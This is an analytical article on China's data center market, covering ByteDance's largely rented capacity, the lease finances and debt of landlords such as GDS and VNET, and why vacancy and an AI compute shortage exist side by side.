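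If SemiAnalysis is right, ByteDance must therefore have many other landlords. Even if it rented every megawatt that Chindata had in May 2025 and every wholesale megawatt that VNET had in June 2026, the total would be 1.8 GW. That overstates ByteDance's share, because Bamboo Works also names Alibaba and Tencent among VNET's customers. At least another 3 GW would have to be elsewhere, nearly all of it rented.

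ByteDance could occupy a fifth of the country's capacity, since the state carriers alone own about 8 GW and many other landlords let whole halls to internet companies. Everlyn and colleagues write that GDS and VNET, the two Chinese landlords listed in the United States, won barely a third of the orders from ByteDance and Alibaba between 2024 and September 2026. If so, foreign investors who follow those two companies see only a minority of these leases. This explanation comes from the same database as the estimate, so it does not independently support the estimate.

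The reported Ulanqab talks are better evidence for an estimate this large. ByteDance would be unlikely to negotiate for 5 or 6 GW in one city if it had only 1 GW in the whole country, but it might well want to double a capacity of nearly 5 GW. On balance the estimate is plausible, and ByteDance is very likely among the largest data center tenants in China, but the public evidence is too limited to tell whether it occupies 4.8 GW or 3 GW.

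Everlyn and colleagues go further and call ByteDance the most important customer "for all wholesale colocation players in the country". The evidence supports this for Chindata and makes it likely for VNET. HEC Tech's figures don't include customer names, so they can't confirm or rule it out for Runze and Data Port.

### Why rent almost everything?

It is unusual for a company of ByteDance's size to rent nearly all its data center capacity. Hyperscalers worldwide own more than half of the capacity they use, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TechInsights' *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators*.

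ByteDance's need for computing capacity grew faster than it could have built data centers. In 2021, Synergy ranked it seventh in the world for data center spending after three years of expansion, according to Computer Weekly's *TikTok's take-off fuels hyperscale datacentre spend by parent company ByteDance*. AI then raised its needs again. In December 2024, daily use of Doubao passed 4 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. HEC Tech put it at more than 12 trillion by March 2025, three months later, which is too little time to plan, approve and build a campus.

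A tenant can often skip the slow work of finding a site and getting some of the permits, because the landlord has already done it. In May 2025, for example, Chindata had land for about 200 MW of projects it had not started building, and energy approvals for 260 MW around Beijing. Its finished halls have usually passed 90% occupancy within three to ten months of opening, so its customers evidently have computers ready to install.

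Renting also ties up less capital, but this matters less because ByteDance could borrow enough to pay for the buildings itself. The second phase in Datong is to cost 4.5 billion yuan ($614 million), or about 24 million yuan per megawatt. At that price, 4.8 GW of buildings would cost ByteDance about 115 billion yuan, or $16 billion. In September 2026, it raised a single loan of $29.6 billion, according to *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia's second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026).

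The building is also a small part of the cost of an AI data center. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the Bayin campus at $8.4 billion, or $38 million per megawatt, which must include the chips. The Datong buildings cost about $3.3 million per megawatt, less than a tenth of that, so owning its AI halls would not greatly change how much ByteDance has to invest. Ordinary servers are much cheaper than AI chips, so for them the building makes up more of the total and renting saves more.

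Leases give ByteDance limited flexibility. Chindata's contracts with its main customers run for 10 to 15 years, mostly 10. They set a minimum capacity that the customer must pay for, and above that the customer pays for what it has installed. This helps a customer that wants to fill a hall gradually, but offers little relief if demand for chatbots collapses early in the contract.

### What does renting cost ByteDance?

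Chindata's accounts allow a rough estimate. It earned about 2.6 billion yuan in the first five months of 2025, which comes to 8 million yuan per megawatt over a full year. If ByteDance paid all its landlords at that rate, the yearly bill would be

4,800 MW × 8 million yuan = 38 billion yuan,

or more than $5 billion. The true figure could be lower, because other landlords may charge less.

Electricity is part of that bill, and ByteDance would pay for it in its own buildings too. In 2024, Chindata paid 31% of its revenue to the three power companies among its five largest suppliers. Without that share, the rent is about 5.5 million yuan per megawatt a year. A megawatt costs 24 million yuan in Datong, which equals a little over four years of this rent, and a typical lease lasts ten years.

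That comparison makes owning look too good, since an owner also pays for staff, repairs, taxes and interest. Chindata's profit is a better guide to what ByteDance might save. Chindata kept about 22% of its revenue as net profit in 2024. The same margin on 38 billion yuan would be about 8 billion yuan a year. HEC Tech said this margin was well above most competitors', so the landlords as a group probably earn less than that from ByteDance. ByteDance would save the whole profit only if it built and ran data centers as cheaply as a specialist does.

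A company that needs space quickly may accept that price. If an AI hall opens half a year late, chips worth several times as much as the building sit idle, while the landlord's profit at Chindata is less than 2 million yuan per megawatt a year. But renting makes less sense once a company knows it will need the space for decades.

### Signs that ByteDance is building more

In June 2026, ByteDance began looking for companies to test its own data centers before they open. According to TMTPost's *字节跳动发布自建数据中心机房综合测试服务供应商意向征询* (2026), it wanted a pool of suppliers for work across China, in buildings with 22 to 60 MW of IT capacity each. The buildings in Datong's second phase, at about 31 MW each, fit this range. Since the pool is national, ByteDance probably expects to finish buildings in several places. The request does not give the number of buildings, so it cannot be used to add capacity to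 the total.

A month later, on 21 July, ByteDance set up subsidiaries in Ulanqab and in Zhongwei, a data center hub in the northwestern region of Ningxia. Park Jeong-min (박정민), in *'데이터센터 확장' 노리는 中 빅테크* (2026), citing Yicai, reported that each had capital of over 200 million yuan and that their registered business was leasing non-residential property. That would suit companies that own buildings and let them to the rest of the group, but it could equally suit companies that rent halls from a landlord. Chindata, ByteDance's main landlord, signed an agreement with Zhongwei in August 2025 to build three campuses there with up to 1.2 GW, so ByteDance may be following it. The capital would pay for less than 10 MW of buildings at Datong prices, so an analyst can infer little about size from a new subsidiary.

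ByteDance has raised its 2026 capital spending by at least 25%, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026), so it has more money for such projects than it planned at the start of the year. Its own buildings are still a small part of the 4.8 GW. The ten in Datong would have about 310 MW, or 6.5%, if they are all the same size. That agrees with SemiAnalysis's statement that ByteDance rents nearly everything, unless it owns other large sites that are not publicly known. The Ulanqab talks are with data center companies, so ByteDance is apparently adding buildings of its own while still renting on a much larger scale.

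### How the other large tenants differ

SemiAnalysis ranks ByteDance ahead of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei by data center capacity used. A ranking by data centers owned could look very different, because Huawei builds nearly all its own, while Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu use a mix of owned and rented buildings.

HEC Tech's reply to the stock exchange reflects the same division. It sorts the industry into state carriers, independent landlords and large internet companies with their own computing resources, and gives Alibaba and Tencent as examples of the last group. It does not list ByteDance there, although it uses Doubao elsewhere to illustrate the growth of AI. Alibaba, Tencent and other companies, such as the online retailer JD.com, also rent from VNET, so an internet company using a VNET hall is not necessarily ByteDance.

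The mix also affects how well outsiders can check each company's capacity. Satellite images work well for Huawei because it both owns and uses its campuses. For Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, they show only the capacity the companies own. For ByteDance, they would show a few hundred megawatts in Datong and miss over 90% of the capacity SemiAnalysis attributes to it.

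## Who owns the buildings, and who pays for them?

The state carriers (China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom) own about a third of China's data center capacity by SemiAnalysis's count. Specialist landlords, internet companies and some industrial firms own the rest. A landlord such as GDS borrows about 60% of the cost of a new building once a tenant has signed a contract, and repays the loan from the rent. The tenant buys the computers, which in an AI hall cost roughly ten times as much as the building.

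### The landlords

The carriers held most of the market in the 2010s, according to Everlyn and colleagues. They now hold about a third, or 8 GW, and some of that serves internet companies. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that China's big technology firms rely as much on state-backed data centers as on their own, and that this may be one reason they spend so much less than their American rivals. If so, the state has paid for buildings that the internet companies would otherwise have had to fund themselves or rent from private landlords.

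GDS and VNET are the easiest landlords for outsiders to study because both list their shares in the United States. VNET started by renting racks to small customers and took on hyperscalers only in 2019, according to Morningstar's *VNET Group Inc*. By the second quarter of 2026, it earned more revenue from wholesale customers (1.10 billion yuan) than from retail ones (1.05 billion yuan). It had 1,007 MW of wholesale capacity in service at the end of June.

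GDS reports floor area, so its power capacity has to be estimated. In June, it had binding commitments for just over 2 GW. Of this, 757 MW was backlog, which customers have ordered but do not yet pay for, so they were using about 1.25 GW. They occupied 79.2% of the finished floor area, according to GDS's second-quarter filing in Hong Kong, which puts the capacity of the finished halls at roughly 1.6 GW. Together, the two companies have about 2.6 GW, or 11% of SemiAnalysis's national total.

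The buildings of unlisted landlords are much harder to count. Even for Chindata, which S&P Global (2025) groups with GDS and VNET as an industry leader, the best public figures are in HEC Tech's reply to the stock exchange.

The newcomers also include HEC Tech, an industrial company, and Envision, the energy company behind the Galaxy campus. The battery maker CATL agreed with VNET in August 2026 to develop gigawatt-scale sites that combine computing with energy supply, but VNET's announcement doesn't give a location or budget. Some tenants are also moving into data center development. The AI company DeepSeek has advertised data center jobs in civil engineering, power and cooling, some of them in Ulanqab, according to Park, who cites Yicai.

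Several kinds of owner often build in the same place. Around Zhangjiakou, northwest of Beijing, Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* locates Alibaba and GDS sites in one county and Tencent and Chindata sites in another. Subtracting the carriers, GDS, VNET and Chindata's 0.8 GW from SemiAnalysis's total leaves about 12.6 GW, more than half of the fleet. Internet companies and dozens of smaller or unlisted landlords own this remainder, and SemiAnalysis has not published how much each owns.

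### Orders, capacity and profits at GDS and VNET

Everlyn and colleagues report that GDS and VNET signed 1.3 GW of wholesale orders in the first half of 2026. The companies' own figures support this. On its August earnings call, GDS (2026) put its bookings for the half-year at 470 MW, and VNET (2026) reported orders of 862 MW since the start of the year:

470 MW + 862 MW = 1,332 MW.

GDS counts only binding commitments as bookings, while VNET's release does not define "order", so the two parts of the sum may not be equally firm.

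SemiAnalysis also claims that GDS and VNET won barely a third of ByteDance's and Alibaba's orders between 2024 and September 2026. This cannot be checked the same way, because neither landlord breaks down its orders by customer. If the claim is right, and ByteDance and Alibaba placed only half of the 1.3 GW of orders, they would have ordered at least 2 GW from all landlords since the start of 2024, including at least 1.3 GW from companies other than GDS and VNET. The true totals would be higher, because these figures leave out everything GDS and VNET sold to them in 2024 and 2025.

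GDS's third-quarter results show that it is building to fill its orders. *GDS Q3 2026*, an article by Sean (2026) in the investor newsletter Second Order, reports that GDS had 191,930 square meters under construction, 164% more than a year earlier, and that customers had committed to 91.3% of it. GDS's backlog in June averaged 3.1 kW per square meter, versus about 2.3 kW in space already in use. At the higher density, the area under construction would hold about 600 MW.

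| | GDS | VNET, wholesale |
|---|---|---|
| In service, June 2026 | about 1.6 GW (estimate) | 1,007 MW |
| In service, September 2026 | not reported in MW | 1,127 MW |
| Share in use, June | 79.2% of floor area | 73.9% of power |
| Share in use, September | 81.2% of floor area | 70.7% of power |
| Capex expected for 2026 | 8.5 billion yuan paid | 10–12 billion yuan, whole company |
| Net debt ÷ yearly EBITDA, mid-2026 | 4.7 | about 4.4, whole company |

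EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, roughly the cash the buildings earn before the landlord pays its lenders. GDS states its own debt ratio. VNET's can be calculated from its accounts, which show 23.4 billion yuan of loans and convertible notes, 7.2 billion yuan of cash and short-term investments, and 918 million yuan of EBITDA in the second quarter. VNET expects 3.55 to 3.75 billion yuan of EBITDA for the whole year, so it is investing about three times what its business earns and has to raise the difference from banks and investors.

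Revenue has grown much more slowly than orders. GDS's third-quarter revenue rose 10.1% to 3.18 billion yuan, according to 中金在线's *万国数据-SW(09698.HK)第三季度归母净亏损为550万元 同比由盈转亏* (2026). VNET's rose 14.8% to 2.96 billion yuan, according to Telecompaper's *Vnet revenues jump nearly 15% in Q3*. Much of the delay between orders and revenue is built into the contracts, because GDS has up to a year to deliver a hall and the customer then takes about another year to fill it.

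Profits are thin or absent. GDS lost 463 million yuan in the last quarter of 2025. It reported a profit of 3.49 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, but its main business still lost money without one-off income, according to Huxiu's *订单跑在收入前* (2026). In the third quarter it lost 5.5 million yuan. Its gross profit fell by 2% even as revenue grew, and by late November its shares had fallen nearly 60% since the start of the year, according to METROHK's *萬國數據季度轉盈為虧，蝕550萬* (2026). VNET lost 136 million yuan in the second quarter, when depreciation on its new halls reduced gross profit.

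### How a lease pays for a building

A GDS customer signs a take-or-pay contract, which means it must pay for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. The contract sets a delivery date up to four quarters away. GDS often reserves more capacity for the customer at the same site, and by August it had 600 MW reserved this way. William Huang, the company's founder and chief executive, said customers had exercised all of their reservations over the previous 12 to 18 months.

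GDS then builds, at about 20 million yuan per megawatt:

100 MW × 20 million yuan = 2 billion yuan.

It plans to borrow 60% of that, or 1.2 billion yuan, mostly as long-term loans from Chinese banks, and to put in the other 800 million yuan itself. Banks seem willing to lend to GDS. It obtained 4.91 billion yuan of new loans and refinancing in the second quarter, according to Pulse 2.0's *GDS Raises Revenue And EBITDA Outlook* (2026).

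Suppliers also cover part of the cost until they are paid. In November, GDS cut the capex it expected to pay in 2026 from 10 billion to 8.5 billion yuan, although its finance chief valued the year's work at around 12 billion. As Sean points out, GDS will pay builders and equipment makers the other 3.5 billion yuan later. Such delays are common in construction, but they mean GDS's cash spending understates how much it is building.

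Once the building opens, the customer moves in over about four quarters. GDS assumes a steady pace, so a new building earns about half its full rent in its first year, while interest is due from the start. When the building is full, GDS expects annual EBITDA of 2.2 million yuan per megawatt, or 220 million yuan for this building, which is 11% of the construction cost.

The landlord can wait for the rent to repay the loan, or sell the finished building to a real estate investment trust (REIT), a fund that owns property, passes most of the income to its investors and trades on a stock exchange. China's first data center REITs listed in 2025, according to Bamboo Works (2025). GDS has sold buildings to one of them and was waiting in August for regulators to approve a second sale. An automated call summary on Roadshowing gives the second sale's target value as 4 to 6 billion yuan, including debt.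 At GDS's building costs, that would pay for 200 to 300 MW of new halls if the buildings it sold carried no loans, and for less if they did. GDS gives up the rent from the buildings it sells, so it has to keep building to increase its income.

### What happens if the rent falls?

A landlord with this much debt is sensitive to small changes in rent. GDS does not publish the rent for its backlog, but its EBITDA was 45.5% of revenue in the second quarter. If the 100 MW building has the same margin, its yearly revenue is

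220 million yuan ÷ 0.455 = 484 million yuan,

and the other 264 million yuan goes on running costs such as electricity. Suppose also that the bank charges 3.5% interest, that the building wears out evenly over 20 years, and that running costs stay the same when rent falls. The interest is then 42 million yuan in a full year and the depreciation is 100 million yuan.

| Fall in revenue | EBITDA, million yuan | EBITDA ÷ building cost | Debt ÷ EBITDA | Pre-tax profit, million yuan | Return on GDS's 800 million |
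|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 220 | 11.0% | 5.5 | 78 | 9.8% |
| 3% | 205 | 10.3% | 5.8 | 63 | 7.9% |
| 10% | 172 | 8.6% | 7.0 | 30 | 3.7% |
| 20% | 123 | 6.2% | 9.7 | −19 | −2.3% |

A 10% fall in revenue removes more than 60% of the profit, because the bank and the power company still want the same amount.

A signed lease delays this danger. GDS's contracts run for five to ten years, according to Huxiu. Repaying the 1.2 billion yuan loan over ten years takes 120 million yuan a year in principal, so a ten-year lease would let GDS repay it before renegotiating the rent. With a five-year lease, GDS would still owe half the loan when the lease ended, and would have to pay about 141 million yuan in principal and interest the next year. It could cover that if revenue fell by 14%, but not if it fell by 20%.

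Prices have moved less than that so far. Daniel Newman, GDS's chief financial officer, expects revenue per square meter to be 3% lower at the end of 2026 than a year earlier and to fall by a similar amount in 2027. He said this is because new halls are increasingly in cheaper locations and older contracts are still adjusting to market prices, which will take about another 18 months. Huang described current prices as stable. If revenue from the five-year lease followed the market down by 3% a year, it would be 14% lower at renewal, a drop the example building could just withstand.

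Price pressure varies, even within one company. VNET's retail prices have risen, with monthly revenue per rented cabinet up 9.9% in a year to 9,799 yuan in the second quarter, although customers were using only 64.5% of the retail cabinets in service.

### What the tenants spend

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion on capex in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Everlyn and colleagues. For the first time on record, all three had negative free cash flow, meaning their capex exceeded the cash from their operations.

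Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published a week before the SemiAnalysis article, is consistent with this. It puts the three companies' capex at 208 billion yuan ($31 billion) for the first half of the year, which implies that spending nearly doubled from the first quarter to the second. Their combined free cash flow was minus 16 billion yuan for the half-year, compared with plus 170 billion yuan for all of 2025.

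Capex also leaves out some of Tencent's spending. In the second quarter, the company had 59 billion yuan of capex and made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments, which it counts in its operating cash flow. The prepayments were almost half of the combined total.

ByteDance publishes no such accounts. Feng reported that it has raised its planned capex for 2026 by at least 25%. It also borrowed $29.6 billion in September, 50% more than the other three companies' capex for a quarter. Rhodium Group calls ByteDance's larger plan the biggest contributor to this year's growth in Chinese AI spending.

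Rhodium Group expects that spending to reach 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, 103% more than in 2025, and to grow by another 39% in 2027. The estimate draws on a survey of 13 companies, including the state carriers, Huawei, two AI labs and four independent landlords. ByteDance is not one of the 13, but the total presumably includes it, since Rhodium Group counts ByteDance's plan toward the growth.

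GDS and VNET together expect to spend about 20 billion yuan in 2026, 2% of Rhodium Group's total. Chips and servers probably make up most of the rest. A tenant's capex does not include its lease, so ByteDance's capex is a poor guide to the size of the halls it occupies.

Rhodium Group estimates that China's AI buildout is 15% to 20% as large as the American one, with US data center investment at around $800 billion this year. Goldman Sachs found a wider gap, with the top American hyperscalers outspending the four largest Chinese firms by about eight to one, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Rhodium Group's figure is the better guide to the country as a whole because it also includes the carriers and landlords, which own much of the capacity in China.

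By SemiAnalysis's count, China has more than 40% as much data center capacity as the United States. That capacity was built up over many years and includes halls full of ordinary servers, while this year's spending goes largely to AI.

Chinese companies also raise the money differently. American hyperscalers have made up for falling cash flow by selling long-term bonds, and five of them raised a net $163 billion of debt in the first half of 2026. Chinese hyperscalers rely on bank loans and share sales. Rhodium Group concludes that China's buildout depends on the stock market staying strong. It adds that the Chinese hyperscalers' own cash comes from businesses such as online shopping and advertising, which suffer when Chinese households spend less.

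### Can the landlords count on the rent?

Some see the landlords as risky, partly because they can depend heavily on a few customers. VNET has more than 7,000 customers, but the top 20 bring in 59.4% of its revenue, according to Quartr's *VNET Group (VNET) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), and Chindata gets over 80% of its revenue from one. Such customers can push landlords to compete for their business, and Everlyn and colleagues write that developers compete heavily on price. A private equity investor told Yicai that many data centers are, in essence, a business of renting out cabinets and financing them. As Park reported, the investor warned that a data center could suffer if it had no stable long-term customers, or if supply nearby grew quickly.

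GDS's executives reply that they build only what customers have already ordered, and that they expect demand to last. Huang guessed that customers moving in would use GPUs, the chips that run most AI, and ordinary processors about equally, so a slowdown in AI chips would not stop all demand. He added that the authorities were selective about which companies got power. Projects need approval from the city, the province and the central government, and this favors large landlords with a track record. Huang has an obvious interest in this argument, but VNET's figures partly support it. At the end of June, customers had committed to 96.3% of the wholesale capacity it had in service.

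The take-or-pay contracts protect landlords less than their name suggests. When an analyst asked in August whether the contracts would protect GDS's revenue if customers' chips arrived late, Newman said the delivery date was fixed but the time allowed for moving in varied by contract. He did not say how much a customer must pay during that time. A chip shortage could therefore reduce GDS's income for several quarters without anyone breaking a contract.

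Outright default by a large tenant is much less likely, because rent is a small part of what these companies spend. ByteDance's estimated rent of about $5 billion a year is less than a fifth of its September loan. A hyperscaler that needed to cut spending would save more by reducing its chip orders than by abandoning its leases. That would hurt the landlord later, when the customer ordered no new halls or demanded a lower rent at renewal.

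Landlords that built first and looked for tenants later have no such protection. S&P Global found that fees and utilization had been falling across China since 2020, as developers built in response to government incentives and the promise of AI demand. It warned of a glut among smaller operators. Data centers run by GDS, VNET and Chindata also use about 16% less energy than a typical Chinese data center, so a small landlord that matches their prices keeps less of the rent.

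## How can data centers stand empty while AI capacity is short?

The empty space is mostly in old halls with too little power per rack for AI, and in newer AI centers that local governments built before they had customers. The shortage is mostly of the large modern halls that ByteDance and Alibaba want, which usually have tenants before they open. The industry ministry reports that 71.4% of the country's rack capacity held equipment at the end of June 2026, so China's data centers as a whole are far from empty. This figure is often confused with vacancy or with the use of AI chips, but any of the three can be high while another is low.

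### One building, three answers

A hypothetical data center can supply 20 MW to its computers. The landlord has leased 19 MW of that capacity to a cloud company. The company has installed machines that draw 12 MW at full load and is waiting for chips to fill the rest. Its machines do useful work for 30% of the hours in a month.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancy (space nobody has leased) | 1 ÷ 20 MW | 5% |
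| Capacity without machines | 8 ÷ 20 MW | 40% |
| Installed machines' idle time | 100% − 30% | 70% |

A journalist could truthfully call this building 95% full, 40% empty or 70% idle. The landlord's bank cares most about the 5% that is unleased, because the tenant pays for the other 19 MW under its lease. Another company looking for space can rent only 1 MW, no matter how little of the leased capacity is in use.

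In June, for example, customers had committed to nearly all of the space in VNET's wholesale halls but were using much less of it. In September, according to Sean, 330 MW was not yet in use, more than the whole Bayin campus had in December 2025.

At an industry summit in Shanghai in November 2026, Zheng Zheng of the network company Shanghai Science and Technology Network Communication recommended that operators separately report how many chips are in racks, how many are allocated to customers, and how many are steadily completing work (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*). He also wanted them to count the days from signing a contract to the first stable job, since a finished hall may be months away from running any jobs.

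### Halls for small customers

Everlyn and colleagues trace the surplus to the industry's history. They write that the United States has for years had campuses of several hundred megawatts, each serving a handful of enormous tenants. China's industry was "built retail-first", which they argue left it with too many buildings and high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity.

A retail customer might be a local bank or a games company that wants ten racks close to its engineers. A landlord serving hundreds of such customers needs small halls in or near big cities, with enough power for ordinary servers. The government's standard 2.5 kW rack reflects those servers. But ByteDance's new cabinets in Datong take 12 kW each, and a rack of AI machines can need 40 kW or more.

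Suppose an older city hall has 400 racks with 4 kW each, or 1.6 MW in total. If a tenant wants AI racks of 40 kW, the power is enough for

1,600 kW ÷ 40 kW = 40 racks,

and the other 360 places stay empty. Even this assumes that the landlord can move power around the room. If the cables to each row of 20 racks carry 80 kW, a row can take two AI racks. Each of those gives off ten times the heat that the cooling system expects in one spot, so the landlord would probably have to bring liquid cooling to the racks, and perhaps strengthen the floor.

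The hall is also too small for training a large model. It could hold two of Huawei's CloudMatrix384 systems, with 768 chips in total. Each system draws nearly 600 kW, which would leave about 400 kW, too little for a third. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, says in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that training a large base model requires a cluster of 10,000 chips. That takes 26 of Huawei's systems and nearly 16 MW, or thirteen such halls. Thirteen halls scattered across a city would work much less well than one campus, because the chips exchange data constantly during training.

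CAICT considers small and medium-sized data centers sufficient for running AI models and for training models with up to about ten billion parameters. A converted data hall in a city could therefore run a chatbot, and being near the chatbot's users would help.

After conversion, 90% of this hall's rack places would be empty, but its power capacity would be fully taken. SemiAnalysis explains in a primer on data center electrical systems that landlords charge per kilowatt per month because floor space costs far less than the electrical equipment. The landlord could therefore earn full rent from a room that looks nearly empty. Vacancy rates can differ widely depending on whether they are based on floor area, racks or power, so a reader comparing two rates needs to know which measure each one uses.

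VNET's accounts partly support the retail-first explanation, because in June its retail customers were using a lower share of capacity than its wholesale customers. But its retail prices had risen over the year, which is hard to reconcile with a severe surplus of retail space, at least where VNET operates. The explanation also doesn't account for idle buildings that opened after 2023 with AI chips already inside.

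### The local AI centers of 2023 to 2025

Many of those buildings came from a wave of local projects that followed the success of ChatGPT. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) reports that in April 2024 Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Centre, warned that many places were building to suit their suppliers' sales plans instead of demand. By October, Helen Fang of the bank HSBC was saying that data centers from government-backed companies "now sit idle". They tended to be far from the largest cities or too small for mainstream customers.

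Construction continued anyway. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) counted 458 tenders connected with AI computing centers in 2024. Some came from very small places, such as Dong'e, a county in Shandong that had planned a center costing 1.5 billion yuan.

MIT Technology Review (2025) described how demand fell through the experience of Xiao Li, a project manager who moved from real estate contracting to AI data centers in 2023. At the height of demand, an Nvidia H100 could cost 200,000 yuan ($28,000) on the black market, and traders in his chat groups boasted about their shipments. By March 2025, he found many sellers and few buyers.

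The magazine's article popularized the estimate that 80% of capacity was idle. The estimate came from Chinese publications, not from a government survey or the magazine's own measurements. A summary that a forum user reposted (Barnsley, *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*) gives it as "up to 80%" of the new computing capacity from this wave. Companies announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024 and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024, as TechSpot also reported. The figure is therefore an upper estimate for the newest AI centers in early 2025, not for the whole fleet, most of which was older and held ordinary servers.

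The owners had expected to rent chips to companies training their own models. TechSpot names DeepSeek as one reason that business weakened, presumably because a company that can download a good model has less reason to train one. Centers in inland provinces, where electricity is cheap, also suffered from their location. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* lists too few fiber-optic cables, too few skilled workers and hardly any local customers. Operators in Zhengzhou, a city in central China, were reportedly giving away vouchers for free computing.

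赛格大道 blames the way local officials are judged for the construction of data centers that have no customers. Superiors look at the money invested, the number of racks and the theoretical computing power, all of which an official can report on opening day, so even an empty center can count as a success for the official. An operator worries about how many hours the chips work and what it costs to produce a million tokens, so an empty center can be a disaster for the operator.

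This is one commentator's argument, but it fits what CAICT wrote in November 2025. CAICT said the load on AI centers varied widely, and it singled out those led by local governments or state-owned platforms as having room for improvement.

Sixth Tone was more hopeful and compared the idle centers to the "dark fiber" left over from an earlier technology bubble, which later proved useful. On this view, owners can refit their centers for new services, and startups in poorer regions get cheap computing. That is plausible for centers whose chips can run current models, but a refit is not enough for a center that lacks a fast connection.

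### What does the 71.4% measure?

In July 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gave a national figure of 71.4% for the end of June. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) translated it as the "utilization rate" of computing facilities, but Xinhua's Chinese report, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026), uses 上架率, or "on-rack rate". This normally means the share of rack capacity that holds equipment, so a rack full of switched-off servers would count as used.

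The ministry's figure also covers all computing facilities, not just AI centers. Neither report gives a definition, so it is unclear whether officials counted racks or their power. If the rate applies to the 13.73 million standard racks that China had at the end of 2025, the unfilled part is

13.73 million × 28.6% × 2.5 kW = 9.8 GW,

about twice ByteDance's estimated capacity in China. Applied to SemiAnalysis's 24 GW, the same rate gives 6.9 GW. Either amount is a lot of empty racks, even though the national rate is well above the 60% target that the state planning agency had set, according to Sixth Tone.

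The 71.4% rate is also consistent with the 43% average load that Rystad's numbers imply for 2025. To produce that load, machines filling 71.4% of the capacity would have to draw about 60% of their maximum power on average, which is plausible.

赛格大道 gives two much lower estimates of how much the chips themselves are used. It says CAICT counted 3.8 billion available card-hours in 2025, of which 1.4 billion, or 36.8%, were used. A card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour. The research institute of Inspur, a server maker, reportedly put average use at about 30%.

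The card-hours probably cover only part of the country. A total of 3.8 billion card-hours equals about 434,000 chips running for all 8,760 hours of a year. According to 周 and 唐, national AI computing grew 177% in a year to 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, so it was about 789 EFLOPS in mid-2025. (An EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second.) To supply all of that, each of the 434,000 chips would have to be nearly twice as fast as an H100, and most Chinese chips are slower. The count therefore probably leaves out at least half of the capacity, perhaps including the big cloud companies' own chips.

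The power involved is also small. At about 1.6 kW per chip, the rate for Huawei's system, the unused card-hours correspond to roughly 0.4 GW. Doubling that to allow for the missing chips still gives less than 1 GW, or under 4% of SemiAnalysis's total. China's idle AI chips are an expensive waste, but they can't account for most of its unfilled rack space.

赛格大道 goes too far when it concludes that more than half of China's 500 AI centers stand vacant, because every center could be using its chips 36.8% of the time. Its best example is one unnamed park in the west that used less than half its computing over the year. The park's new hall was designed for 100,000 Chinese chips, but less than 20% of it had equipment installed.

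### A shortage at the same time

Demand for AI grew while these centers stood idle. China's AI services processed about 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024 and more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026, according to official data in CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026). Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that almost no cards in Alibaba Cloud's servers were idle. He was defending heavy spending, but the growth in tokens makes his statement believable. Export restrictions also limit the supply of chips, so a tenant with data center space may still be short of computing power.

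*China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reported in July that advanced computing was scarce while weaker chips went underused. The reasons included incompatible software, poor coordination between buyers and sellers, and inadequate scheduling. According to CAICT, a company that moves its model from one maker's chips to another's may have to rewrite much of its code. This can make idle chips expensive to use even when the chips themselves are cheap.

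At the Shanghai summit, Zheng said that surplus and shortage at the same time were "the real problem" and divided the mismatch into three types:

- **Type of chip.** Training needs large clusters, while inference, the running of finished models, needs small amounts of computing for many users. CAICT expects demand to move from over 70% training to over 70% inference, so a center designed for training may need new software and new customers.
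- **Time.** Capacity runs short at peak hours and stands idle at others. Suppose a center is full for eight hours a day and 30% busy for the other sixteen. Its average use is only 53%, yet it turns customers away every day. Zheng pointed out that the market had no time-of-use pricing to encourage them to wait.
- **Place.** Regions with cheap power lack customers, and regions with customers lack power.

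Xie Rendong of Tencent Financial Cloud told the same audience that demand was growing three times faster than supply. His employer sells computing power, which gives him a reason to talk up the shortage. He reported that computing rentals rose 62% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, and said he expected rented computing to grow from 5% to 30% of total supply within three years.

Rental prices could test these statements. If the mismatch is real, rents for the best chips should rise while rents for older or less compatible ones stay low, rather than moving together as they would if any idle chip could replace a scarce one. The market data company SMM published a rental index at the summit with reference prices for each GPU model, but Yicai Global did not quote any of them.

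Local governments are still building. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that some experts feared overbuilding as towns and counties competed for data centers. Shatian, a coastal town in Guangdong, had announced a computing park for 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion), due by 2030. At GDS's costs, that would pay for about 5 GW of buildings. If the money also has to cover chips, at the estimated cost of VNET's Bayin campus, it would pay for less than 400 MW. Jiashan, a county bordering Shanghai, had opened the first half of a 5-billion-yuan center. Neither place has the inland centers' problem of distance, so their success will depend more on whether they find tenants and suitable chips.

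### Is China empty?

The description fits some of the local AI centers of 2023 to 2025 and probably many older, low-power halls. It doesn't fit the halls that large landlords such as GDS, VNET and Chindata build to order, or the Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, which had customers before most of it was built. But these examples are only a small part of the fleet. GDS, VNET and Chindata together have about 3.4 GW, or 14% of SemiAnalysis's total.

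For everything else, the ministry's rate is the best public evidence, and it suggests that China's data centers are not mostly empty. Some of the 28.6% of racks without equipment belong to tenants who have not moved in yet, so the share that nobody has leased may be well below 28.6%. But the rate does not show whether an AI center's owner has filled its racks with chips that nobody rents.

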